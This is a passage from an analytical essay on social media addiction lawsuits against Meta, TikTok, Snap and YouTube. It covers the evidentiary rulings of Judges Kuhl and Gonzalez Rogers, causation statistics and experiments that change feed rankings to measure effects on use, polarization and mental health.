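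Fast Company reported that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, implied the study was flawed because it had not overcome "expectation effects". People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better when they stop using it, and report that they do. Drug researchers control for this by giving some patients a placebo, but a break from Facebook has no placebo because participants know whether they are taking one.

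Some of Stone's colleagues had been less sure of this explanation. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage, and another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Expectations are a serious problem in this kind of research, but they were a reason to design a better study, such as one in which a third group gave up some other app for the same week.

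Even a perfect version of Mercury would not separate the effects of design from those of content, because people who leave Facebook give up both its features and its posts. It would help with general causation by showing that Facebook can make people feel worse. A plaintiff would still have to connect that effect to the feature she was suing over, such as autoplay or notifications, and to an illness rather than a temporary low mood.

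#### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

TikTok's safety staff wrote in 2021 that compulsive use was "rampant" and correlated with anxiety, poorer memory and poorer concentration. The correlation does not prove that compulsive use caused these problems, and TikTok has accused its opponents of quoting old documents out of context.

*New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes an October 2025 hearing at which the plaintiffs' lawyers displayed documents from all four companies. In the YouTube documents, staff warned that people who watch videos for a quick lift in mood can become addicted. The Snap documents linked the company's streaks to compulsive use.

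The companies answered that the plaintiffs were actually complaining about content. Meta's lawyer, Ashley Simonsen, pointed out that Facebook also has notifications and endless scroll, yet K.G.M. was not addicted to Facebook. Like the example of the paint-drying feed, this suggests that the features alone were not enough to cause addiction, but they could still have contributed.

Snap answered R.K.C., the plaintiff in the second case, with records showing that he had used accounts linked to his phone number for less than four minutes in total. His lawyers said he probably had other accounts. If he had no others, no internal study of streaks could have proved that streaks harmed him.

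### What the companies knew and what they caused

Suppose a bakery manager writes to a colleague that a new loaf is making customers ill, and the bakery keeps selling it. The message is powerful evidence that the bakery was careless, but it doesn't settle whether the loaf caused the illness. The manager could be mistaken, and the customers could have fallen ill for some other reason. A loaf could also make customers ill without anyone at the bakery suspecting it.

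An Instagram researcher called the app a drug and described herself and her colleagues as "basically pushers". Her message is evidence that someone at Meta was worried and that the company had a reason to investigate, but it is not a measurement of anyone's dependence. If she based her opinion on a study, the study is better evidence of harm than the message.

Hearsay rules make a similar distinction. A lawyer can usually show jurors a message to prove that a company received a warning, even if the jurors may not treat the warning as true. Federal courts also generally let jurors consider an employee's statement about her own work as evidence that the statement is true. California's rule is narrower and usually requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company. A chat between two researchers may therefore prove less in state court in Los Angeles than in federal court in Oakland.

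In her June 2026 order in the states' case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used Meta's documents to assess both knowledge and intent. The states accused Meta of deceiving the public by denying that its products were addictive, so it mattered what its executives knew. Meta argued that the beliefs of some employees did not prove that the people who made its public statements shared them. But executives including Zuckerberg and Mosseri had received emails about problematic use, and she held that this and other evidence would allow a jury to find that they knew. On intent, she cited a document about teenagers' sensitivity to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. An employee had said this sensitivity "presents opportunities for us".

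The judge relied on the documents together with expert opinions and, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the states, found enough for a trial on whether the design harmed teenagers. She did not find that it had harmed them, but her ruling shows how internal documents can help prove causation. For example, an expert can use a company's data on late-night notifications along with published research on sleep and depression.

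### Who may explain the documents

California allows experts to rely on material that others in their field would reasonably use, and to give opinions on matters beyond ordinary experience. In September 2025, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court applied these rules to Gary Goldfield, one of the plaintiffs' proposed experts on the mental health effects of social media. The judge allowed him to draw on the companies' internal documents, but not to testify that the companies "knew or should have known" that children were especially vulnerable. The companies had argued that such testimony was outside his expertise.

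Judge Kuhl admitted ten of the plaintiffs' eleven proposed experts but barred them from discussing the companies' intentions, Bloomberg Government reported. That limit is sensible, because an expert on mental health has no special insight into an executive's motives, and jurors might give the expert's guess more weight than it deserves. Jurors may need an expert to explain whether a survey measures compulsive use or whether its sample was large enough, but they can read an email and decide for themselves what its sender knew.

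Arturo Béjar is a more complicated witness because he worked for the company. The plaintiffs put him forward as one of the eleven, and the companies asked Kuhl to exclude his testimony. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, a former employee can describe what he saw, heard and did, even if he doesn't qualify as an expert. So Béjar could tell jurors what he reported to an executive and how the executive replied, which might prove that the company had been warned. If a court accepts him as an engineering expert, he can also explain how companies test features and whether a safer design was practical.

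Béjar could testify that infinite scroll was meant to increase time spent if he was in the meeting where the team set that goal, but not if he only inferred it from the finished product. His engineering experience wouldn't qualify him to testify that infinite scroll makes teenagers depressed, so the plaintiffs need other witnesses to prove that link.

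## Expert testimony that design can cause mental harm

Béjar could tell jurors how Instagram keeps teenagers scrolling, but not that scrolling makes them ill. To show that it does, the California plaintiffs offered ten other witnesses, mostly psychiatrists, psychologists and researchers who study children's use of media. The companies asked Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court to exclude all eleven. She excluded one of them in a ruling on 22 September 2025.

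The experts' subject was general causation, so they could leave it to other witnesses to explain what had happened to a particular plaintiff.

### How a California judge screens experts

California judges follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which a small maker of dental implants claimed as much as $1.2 billion in lost profits. Its expert assumed that the company would have grown like the industry's leaders, and the California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of that testimony. Under *Sargon*, a judge excludes an opinion if it relies on material that experts in the field would not reasonably use, if the material it relies on does not support the expert's reasons, or if it is speculation. The judge examines the expert's method, but may not choose between competing experts or exclude an opinion because she finds it unpersuasive.

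The companies relied on *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), which concerned whether a diabetes drug caused heart failure. The plaintiffs' expert based his opinion on a single trial, in which patients taking the drug were hospitalized for heart failure more often than the other patients. The researchers who ran the trial had warned that this might be a fluke, because they had tested many outcomes. A trial that checks 20 unrelated outcomes will, on average, produce one "significant" result by luck. The expert admitted that the result could have been chance, yet he disregarded other human studies that found no link. The appeal court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

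Kuhl thought the social media experts were more like those in *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024). A railway worker's son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's death from non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The trial judge excluded three experts because no study had linked that cancer to diesel exhaust. The appeal court reversed that decision, holding that an expert does not need a study that states his conclusion. Researchers may not have finished the relevant work when the first victims of a new product sue. Even when they have, epidemiologists measure associations, and someone still has to judge whether an association is causal.

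The plaintiffs' experts had reviewed many studies of several kinds. Gary Goldfield, for example, reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Kuhl left the flaws of individual studies to cross-examination. She was probably right under *Sargon*, but the standard is low, since a judge excludes only opinions that are "clearly invalid and unreliable". Her ruling let jurors hear the experts but did not endorse their opinions.

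Kuhl excluded Lotte Rubaek, who leads a team in Denmark that treats children who harm themselves and who had sat on Meta's expert panel on suicide and self-injury. Rubaek had not reviewed the research systematically or studied how features affect children in general. Kuhl held that being able to identify what contributed to one patient's injury does not qualify a clinician to testify about how notifications affect children in general.

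The companies also objected to the term "social media addiction", which does not appear in the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use. Law360's *Courts Must Stick To The Science On Digital Addiction Claims* points out that courts disagree on whether a condition's absence from the manual is reason enough to exclude testimony about it. Kuhl held that it was not. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, diagnoses addiction by four signs: loss of control, compulsion, craving, and continued use despite bad consequences. The companies' lawyers suggested that this would cover any hobby, and asked her about someone who runs three miles every other day and is irritable when work prevents it. Lembke said she would not call that addiction, because nothing in the example suggested that the running was out of control or harmful.

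### The nine Bradford Hill criteria

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped link smoking with lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before treating an association as causal. Several of the plaintiffs' experts used his list. The table applies it to the claim that heavy social media use causes depression in teenagers.

| Criterion | Question | Heavy use and teenage depression |
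|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among people with the exposure? | Modestly. In one US survey, frequent users were 35% more likely to report persistent sadness. Smokers' risk of lung cancer is at least ten times that of non-smokers |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find the same thing? | Often in surveys, less reliably in experiments |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one illness, and the illness with few other exposures? | No. Depression has many causes |
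| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | In some studies that follow teenagers over time, use predicts later depression. Depression may also lead to more use |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more illness? | Yes, for hours of use, especially among girls |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes. Lost sleep and unflattering comparisons with others are two |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known? | Partly. Depressive symptoms among US teenagers rose in the early 2010s as smartphones spread, but other things changed too |
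| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Sometimes, and by a small amount on average |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Gambling is the usual comparison |

Of the nine Bradford Hill criteria for judging causation, only temporality is essential, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Bradford Hill did not say how many of the others must be met. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, concluded that the evidence met all nine, though it is hard to accept that it met the specificity criterion. The companies complained that she had not explained how much weight she gave each criterion. Kuhl replied that an expert has to explain the weighting when some criteria point against causation, and Twenge thought that none did.

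A better objection was that the experts had combined many illnesses. In 2023 a federal judge rejected testimony that taking the painkiller acetaminophen in pregnancy causes autism and ADHD in children, partly because the experts had mixed the two with other disorders. Kuhl distinguished that case because the social media plaintiffs allege a wide range of harms. This is reasonable for general causation, but combining illnesses can hide which ones social media causes. If social media made teenagers lonelier but had no effect on eating disorders, a combined analysis would still find harm, and that finding would not help the 14-year-old in the earlier example.

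The experts also grouped the platforms together. Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician, compared them to cigarettes, which doctors warn against without naming each brand. The comparison suits Instagram and TikTok better than YouTube. Kara Bagot, a child psychiatrist, accepted that people sometimes use YouTube in ways that are not social media. Kuhl thought that a plaintiff would therefore have to show that she was hurt by YouTube's social media features rather than by just watching videos.

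The nine criteria also don't separate design from content, so an expert who applies them to hours of social media use learns only about the effect of time spent on social media.

### What the studies have found

The 35% figure in the table comes from a federal survey of US high school students, which Christakis cited. Frequent users were also 21% more likely to have seriously considered suicide and 16% more likely to have made a plan. The researchers surveyed each student once, so they could not tell whether the social media use came first. Christakis acknowledged that sadness might lead to social media use, but thought it more likely that each made the other worse.

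*Time Spent on Social Media and Risk of Depression in Adolescents* (Liu et al., 2022) pooled 26 studies and found that the odds of depressive symptoms were 60% higher among heavier users. Most of the studies were one-off surveys, which can't show whether the heavier use or the symptoms came first.

In a 2019 paper that sceptics often cite, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being, which they considered too small to matter. Twenge answered that heavier users were still more likely to have low well-being. The correlation accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in well-being between teenagers. But if 10 in 100 teenagers have seriously low well-being, and well-being follows a bell curve, it implies about 11 in 100 among the heavier-using half and 9 in 100 among the lighter-using half. That difference of roughly a fifth is close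 to the survey figures that the plaintiffs' experts rely on. The two sides disagree more about whether the association is causal and whether it matters than about its size.

Experiments are better evidence of cause. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, Allcott and another team asked people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The emotional state of those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations more than that of people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. If 10 in 100 people had been in a poor emotional state, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations for everyone would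 reduce that to about 9.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not statistically distinguish from zero. Twenge puts more weight on trials in which people cut down for at least two weeks, since a shorter break might not help.

These averages don't rule out serious harm to a minority. They also come largely from adults, who reported their own moods and knew whether they had given up the app. The plaintiffs are suing over what happened to children during years of use, so studies of adults who gave up Facebook for a few weeks are weak evidence for or against their claim.

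The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2024 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health "at the population level". The companies cited this report against several experts. Goldfield had read it and disagreed with its methods. The conclusion is compatible with harm to particular groups, which is all that general causation requires, but it undermines Bagot's and Christakis's statements that scientists have reached a consensus.

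The companies could also point to a 2025 article by the neuroscientist Eva Telzer, one of the plaintiffs' experts, and four colleagues. It described the associations between adolescents' social media use and well-being as "inconclusive". Telzer testified that newer studies, taken together, showed "causal links between social media use and depression". Kuhl left the companies to raise the contradiction in cross-examination, where it could be damaging.

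### From relative risk to one plaintiff

A general formula covers the earlier example, in which heavy use made the difference for 5 of 15 depressed heavy users. Relative risk (RR) is the illness rate among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. If the association is entirely causal, then:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

A relative risk of 1.6 gives (1.6 − 1) / 1.6, or 37.5%. A relative risk of 2 gives (2 − 1) / 2, or 50%, which is just short of the civil standard. The 35% increase in the federal survey gives 0.35 / 1.35, or about 26%.

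Liu's figure of 1.6 is an odds ratio, which is slightly higher than the relative risk. If 20 in 100 light users have depressive symptoms, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.6 gives odds of 0.4, which is about 29 in 100. The relative risk is then 1.43, and the probability of causation is about 30%.

California does not require a relative risk above 2 for general causation, which requires only proof that the product can cause the illness. A real relative risk of 1.1 would be enough. For specific causation, a California appeal court described 2 as the threshold in *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), but only for cases that rest on population statistics alone. When the relative risk is lower, a doctor who has examined the plaintiff can supply the remaining evidence. The plaintiff may also belong to a group at higher risk than average. If that group's relative risk is 3, the probability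 that the product caused her illness rises to 67%, but showing this would require a study of that group.

In *Garner*, the appeal court let jurors hear the expert's opinion that diesel exhaust was more likely than not a cause, although his own figures fell far below the line. He calculated that exhaust had caused at most 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people exposed as the father had been. About 20,000 Americans in a million develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma at some point. Even if every extra cancer had been a lymphoma, the formula would give 3,875 / 23,875, or 16%. However, railway workers sue under a federal statute with an unusually lenient test of causation, so a social media plaintiff should not expect to win with figures like these.

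### The federal rulings

In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required since December 2023 that the party offering an expert persuade the judge that the opinion, more likely than not, has a sufficient factual basis and reliably applies reliable methods. The committee behind the amendment thought too many judges were leaving these questions to jurors.

Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), by three defence lawyers, criticises Judge Gonzalez Rogers for admitting much of the plaintiffs' general causation testimony over objections that the experts relied on general research and had not connected it to particular features. It contrasts her decision with litigation over the blood pressure drug valsartan and over Sig Sauer pistols, in which judges excluded experts. The lawyers have a point about the text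 of the rule. Judge Kuhl, in state court, could reject several similar objections as attacks on the experts' conclusions and not their methods, but a federal judge must also ask whether the method, reliably applied, leads to the conclusion.

In February 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude six experts who were due to testify in the Breathitt County case about the disruption and costs that social media allegedly caused school districts (Eslinger, 2026, *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*). The companies then tried to bar testimony that students were "addicted", and the district tried to limit what some of the defence experts could say (Dinzeo, 2026, *Social media firms, Ky. schools clash over evidence*).

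On 30 March the judge excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts. The companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). She also limited evidence from abroad and allowed some testimony about content.

The rulings were less one-sided than they sound. An expert who says that researchers have not proved harm is criticising the plaintiffs' evidence, while one who says that social media is harmless is making a claim that needs its own evidence. A study too small to detect an effect supports the criticism, but it doesn't show that social media is harmless. The district had the burden of proof, so the companies did not have to prove that their products were safe. Still, jurors might have assumed that scientists agreed if they heard the district's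 experts describe harm and none of the companies' experts deny it. Fortune (2026) reported that the district settled in May, so no jury heard the case under these rulings.

### The same posts with different features

In both courts, the companies mainly objected that the experts could not separate the effects of features from the effects of posts. Their lawyers asked Bagot whether she knew of any study in which two groups saw the same images, videos and posts but used different features. She could not name one offhand, "mainly because the content is sort of intertwined with the features". The companies argued that Kuhl had to exclude her testimony because of this answer alone.

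Kuhl answered that the law did not require the experts to rule out content, since design need not be the only cause. Jurors already sort out overlapping causes in other cases. If an employee became depressed after an unlawful dismissal while also going through a divorce, the jury has to decide how much of her depression to blame on the employer.

Gonzalez Rogers took the same view in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The companies argued that she could not consider expert evidence that failed to separate protected features from unprotected ones, but she found no persuasive authority for that rule. Her jury would have had to infer more than Kuhl's, because she had already barred claims over endless feeds and engagement algorithms. Research on social media as a whole therefore had to support claims about features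 such as weak parental controls and missing time limits.

Kuhl also noted that many of the studies had found harm regardless of what the participants were viewing. She wrote that reliance on such studies "tends to suggest" that the harm is content-neutral, and therefore caused by the design features that all users share.

This inference is much weaker than the legal argument. Finding harm "regardless of content" can mean that researchers recorded what people watched and found that those who watched football fared as badly as those who watched dieting videos, which would be good evidence against content as the explanation. It can also mean that researchers never recorded what people watched, in which case the finding cannot show that design, rather than content, caused the harm. Telzer called her research "content agnostic", which Kuhl took to mean that it did not consider the type of content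 at all.

In this invented example, 10% of light users are depressed. Of 1,000 heavy users, 400 see a lot of posts about appearance and 600 do not. The table gives the share of heavy users who are depressed under two explanations.

| Explanation | 400 who see many appearance posts | 600 who do not | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features cause the extra depression | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Appearance posts cause it | 20% | 10% | 14% |

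A researcher who records only hours of use finds 14% against 10% in both cases. Recording the topics would distinguish the two cases here, but might not in a real feed, because most feeds may share the harmful content. For example, football videos and dieting videos can both show people who look happier and fitter than the viewer. Heavy use could also cause harm that involves neither posts nor the disputed features, such as through quarrels with friends in private messages.

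Lembke gave a more direct reason to blame design. She testified that people come to YouTube for one type of video and soon end up watching things they never meant to watch, because "the medium will overtake the significance of the content". This plausibly explains how compulsive use develops, but it doesn't establish that the videos are irrelevant to the harm that follows, particularly when that harm is an eating disorder. Christakis argued that nobody sees posts on social media without features designed to increase engagement. That is true, but it also means that a study of the whole app can't separate harm caused by the features from harm caused by the posts.

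Bagot pointed out that researchers cannot run a double-blind trial of social media, in which neither they nor the participants know who is in which group. That explains why the trials are imperfect, but researchers can still vary a feature. In a 2016 experiment, Lauren Sherman and colleagues showed photos to teenagers in a brain scanner and varied whether a given photo had many or few likes. The teenagers' brains responded differently depending on the number of likes. But the researchers did not measure illness, and Bagot agreed that neither of the two Sherman studies she cited had found that likes harmed teenagers' mental health.

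Kleemans and colleagues came closer to demonstrating harm in 2018, when they showed teenage girls either original or retouched selfies. Girls who saw the retouched selfies felt worse about their bodies immediately afterwards. The companies objected that the harm came from looking at other people's pictures. Kuhl answered that a company can be liable for a tool that changes the message of a user's post, as Snap could be for its speed filter. Meta's test of hidden like counts also changed a feature, without changing the posts. The effects measured in all these studies were much milder than a diagnosable disorder.

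*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), one of the best studies of harm from a whole platform, uses Facebook's arrival at American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006 to estimate its effect on students. Their mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. The most likely reason, according to the paper, was unfavourable comparisons with other students. Facebook then had no like button or autoplay, and for nearly all of that period it had no central feed. The study is good evidence that social media can harm young people, but also that it can do so without most of the features in these lawsuits, which complicates the plaintiffs' theory of design.

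The experiment the companies' lawyers described may be impossible for the most important features. Suppose researchers gave half of a group of teenagers an endless feed and the other half a feed that stopped after 100 posts, with both feeds drawing from the same pool of posts. If the endless feed worked as its designers intended, the teenagers who had it would see more posts, so any extra illness could come from the scrolling itself or from the additional posts. That result would still support the weaker version of the plaintiffs' claim, that the feature kept a girl watching posts that hurt her. Ranking is easier to isolate, because researchers can show people the same posts in a different order.

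## Experiments that change the ranking and keep the posts the same

Suppose an app has 10,000 posts that it could show teenagers this week. Researchers toss a coin for each of several thousand girls. If it lands heads, the app orders the posts by how long the girl is likely to watch each one. If it lands tails, it orders the same posts by how likely she is to say afterwards that each was worth her time. Both groups keep the endless feed, autoplay and notifications. After a year, doctors examine all the girls without knowing which ranking each one had. If clearly more girls are ill in the watch-time group, the objective caused the difference, because chance decided who got which ranking.

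No published trial appears to have done all of this, though several have done parts of it. Even a trial that did all of it would not hold constant what the girls saw, because nobody looks at 10,000 posts in a week and a girl sees whatever the app puts near the top.

### Two paths from the objective to illness

The objective can affect a girl's health in two main ways:

objective → ranking → **which posts she sees** → health

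objective → ranking → **how long, how late and how habitually she scrolls** → health

The total effect is the difference in illness between the two groups, through all paths combined. It is the answer to the but-for question about the objective, which is whether the plaintiff would have stayed well if the company had ranked for something else. Courts also care about the path. Judge Kuhl let plaintiffs argue that an app hurt children whatever they watched, which fits the second path, but struck the claims about recommended challenge videos, which belong to the first.

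In this invented example, girls whose feeds are ranked by watch time scroll for two hours a day, and girls with the other ranking scroll for one. A third group has the watch-time ranking, but the app closes after an hour.

| Ranking | Daily use | Girls who become depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Worth her time | 1 hour | 9 in 100 |
| Watch time, app closes | 1 hour | 11 in 100 |
| Watch time | 2 hours | 12 in 100 |

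The total effect is three extra cases in 100. Two of them appear when the posts change but the time spent does not, so they came through content. The third appears with the second hour, but that hour also brings more posts, so the case might be due to more dieting videos rather than lost sleep.

The third group is necessary because researchers can't reliably separate the paths by comparing girls in the watch-time group who scrolled for one hour with those who scrolled for two. The experiment randomly assigned the ranking but not the hours, and the girls who scrolled longer may have been unhappier to begin with.

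### Turning the ranking off

The first large trials compared a platform's usual ranking with a feed that listed the newest posts first. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to such a feed. Guess and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. The users also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook.

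This is good evidence that Meta's ranking increased use. It is weaker evidence about the engagement objective, because a newest-first feed has its own side effects, such as favouring accounts that post often. The trial also studied politics, not health, and found no detectable change in users' political attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues suspected that turning off a ranked feed might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Some had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could also measure the effect of turning the ranking on.

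Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to the ranked feed. It fell by 0.06 among those who switched away from it, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, political opinions became more conservative when the ranking was turned on but did not shift back when it was turned off. One reason was that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the ranking was turned off.

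The same could happen with dieting accounts. If a girl has used Instagram for five years, the ranking has influenced whom she follows, so a newest-first feed would not show her the posts she would have seen had Instagram never ranked for engagement. A trial that switches the ranking off may therefore understate the harm the ranking did. Plaintiffs can use this to explain a disappointing result, but it isn't evidence that the ranking caused harm. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being in either direction, using survey questions about life satisfaction.

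### Ranking by what people say they want

A fairer comparison gives the alternative feed an objective too. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants read the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and rated how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

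Twitter's picks made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier than the newest tweets did. They also made readers slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had predicted that the ranking would make people feel better, on the theory that happy users come back. Participants liked Twitter's picks slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political picks less (by 0.18).

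The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's feed, and more happiness. This comparison comes closer than any other in these studies to changing only the objective, because both feeds drew on the same small pool of tweets.

Every feed contained ten tweets, so the study measured the effect of ranking through the content users saw, but not through the time they spent on the platform. Nobody used the third feed, and brief anger at a tweet is very different from an illness. Twitter's ranking had also chosen about half the tweets in the pool, so the pool favoured that ranking.

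The method could still be useful in a lawsuit. A company that kept its records could rescore the posts available to a particular plaintiff on a particular night and list what she would have seen under another objective. For Nylah Anderson's family, the list would show whether a differently trained feed would have shown her the choking video. The method could not predict what a child would have done next, including whether she would have kept scrolling.

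On most platforms, outsiders don't know exactly what the ranking maximises. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) treats X's ordinary feed as an engagement feed but notes that modern feeds also optimise for other things. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues avoided this problem by writing their own rankings for Bluesky, a social network that lets users install custom feeds. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), they assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one reduced the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies, and one showed the newest posts first.

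After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the newest-first feed. They also overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. People enjoyed Bluesky more with the feed that gave less prominence to the loudest accounts.

Very few people in the study reacted to the toxic posts, and those with the engagement feed reacted to them no more than the others did. A few very active users produced most of the reactions, and the ranking then spread the posts to everyone else. If Instagram works similarly, a company can't assume that a girl saw dieting videos because she had shown interest in them. Other users' reactions alone might have led the ranking to show them to her.

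### Reordering people's real feeds

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help by using a browser extension that intercepts posts before they reach the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, which later appeared in *Science*. For a week, the extension moved posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms further down some people's feeds and added more of these posts to other people's feeds. Each group had its own comparison group, and 1,256 people completed the experiment.

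People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about two and a half degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about five points out of 100 and sadness by about four, and seeing more raised them by about the same amounts. These changes in emotion had faded by the survey after the experiment. Time spent on X didn't change significantly, so the effects probably came through content.

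Because 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, expectation effects are less of a problem here than in the trials in which people gave up Facebook. But Piccardi and colleagues sorted posts by their content rather than by how users were predicted to respond. A company could adopt the same filter and still rank everything else for engagement.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these trials. It randomly assigned 9,386 adults to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of the alternatives added posts, and two of those also removed some. The other two only reordered the existing posts. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity, and the other did the same and also moved down posts with insults and outrage.

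On average, the five alternative rankings reduced Facebook use by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit use by 0.2 minutes, but increased X use by 0.32 minutes. These changes are small, but people in the study averaged only about three minutes a day on X. If a ranking designed to be kinder can also increase use, a company will find it harder to argue that a safer feed would have ruined its product. The increase on X also complicates the case for plaintiffs who say that X had already tuned its ranking to keep people there as long as possible.

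The extension could reorder only the batch of posts that each platform had already picked, usually a few dozen. Anyone who scrolled to the end of the batch saw the same posts in either order. The extension also left photos and videos without text in place, because the scoring programs could score only text. On an app made mostly of videos, this method would leave much of the feed in its original order.

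### The trials that measured mental health

Stray and colleagues asked participants how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) used questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean worse mental health, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

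| Trial | Change to the feed | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | All five alternatives | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts moved up | −0.006 | −0.061 to 0.049 |
| Stray and colleagues | The same, with toxic posts moved down | 0.003 | −0.050 to 0.056 |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |

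The first row rules out an average improvement as large as the 0.06 that people gained by leaving Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants used the three sites for about eight and a half minutes a day, and it did not change the feeds on their phones. A teenager who scrolls for three hours has far more exposure to ranked feeds, so the result is weak evidence that ranking is harmless to her.

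In the experiment in the last row, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid posts and comments that at least a third of readers would probably call toxic. For half of the treatment group, they also hid language that a program scored highly for treating opponents as inferior or less than human. The effects of the two versions did not differ significantly. Surprisingly, after six weeks, hiding this material had raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no effect, so the interruption itself didn't cause the increase. People in the treatment group also felt lonelier, and the researchers suggest that they had lost touch with what their friends and political allies were arguing about.

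I would not rely heavily on one experiment with 664 people in the analysis, especially when the effect is larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook altogether.

 

Still, the two waves of the experiment, one during the election campaign and one the following summer, gave similar results, and symptoms remained higher at twelve weeks. The finding shows that we can't conclude that engagement ranking makes people ill just because it shows them more angry posts and those posts make them angry. Hiding dieting videos might have the opposite effect, though, because they are very different from political insults.

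None of these trials helps much with the second path. Stray and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues all studied adults, and none of them report compulsive use as an outcome. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* is a registered plan for an experiment on women aged 18 to 26, who are closer to the plaintiffs in age and sex. It assigns them videos drawn from different mixtures, but in a single session, which is too short to cause illness or form a habit.

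### The missing trial

A trial that could answer the plaintiffs' question would enrol teenagers, with their parents' consent, and change the ranking inside the apps on their phones. It would need at least the three groups in the invented example above. A fourth group, with posts in random order, would show whether any deliberate ranking made a difference. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment that used random order in this way, though it tested people's beliefs, not their health.

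The researchers would measure late-night use from the apps' own logs, ask participants about loss of control, and have them interviewed by clinicians who don't know which group each participant is in. They would also need to include new users, since years of engagement ranking have already shaped which accounts existing users follow.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of girls become depressed in a year with the watch-time ranking and 9% with the alternative. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 13,500 girls in each group. For an eating disorder that affects 1.1% with one ranking and 1% with the other, they would need about 163,000 in each group. If they compared questionnaire scores instead, they would need only about 6,300 in each group to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, but a score is less direct evidence of the injuries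 in the lawsuits.

Outside researchers would struggle to recruit so many. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants, and they think they used up most of what the US market research industry could supply for a few weeks. Browser extensions also can't reorder the feed inside a phone app.

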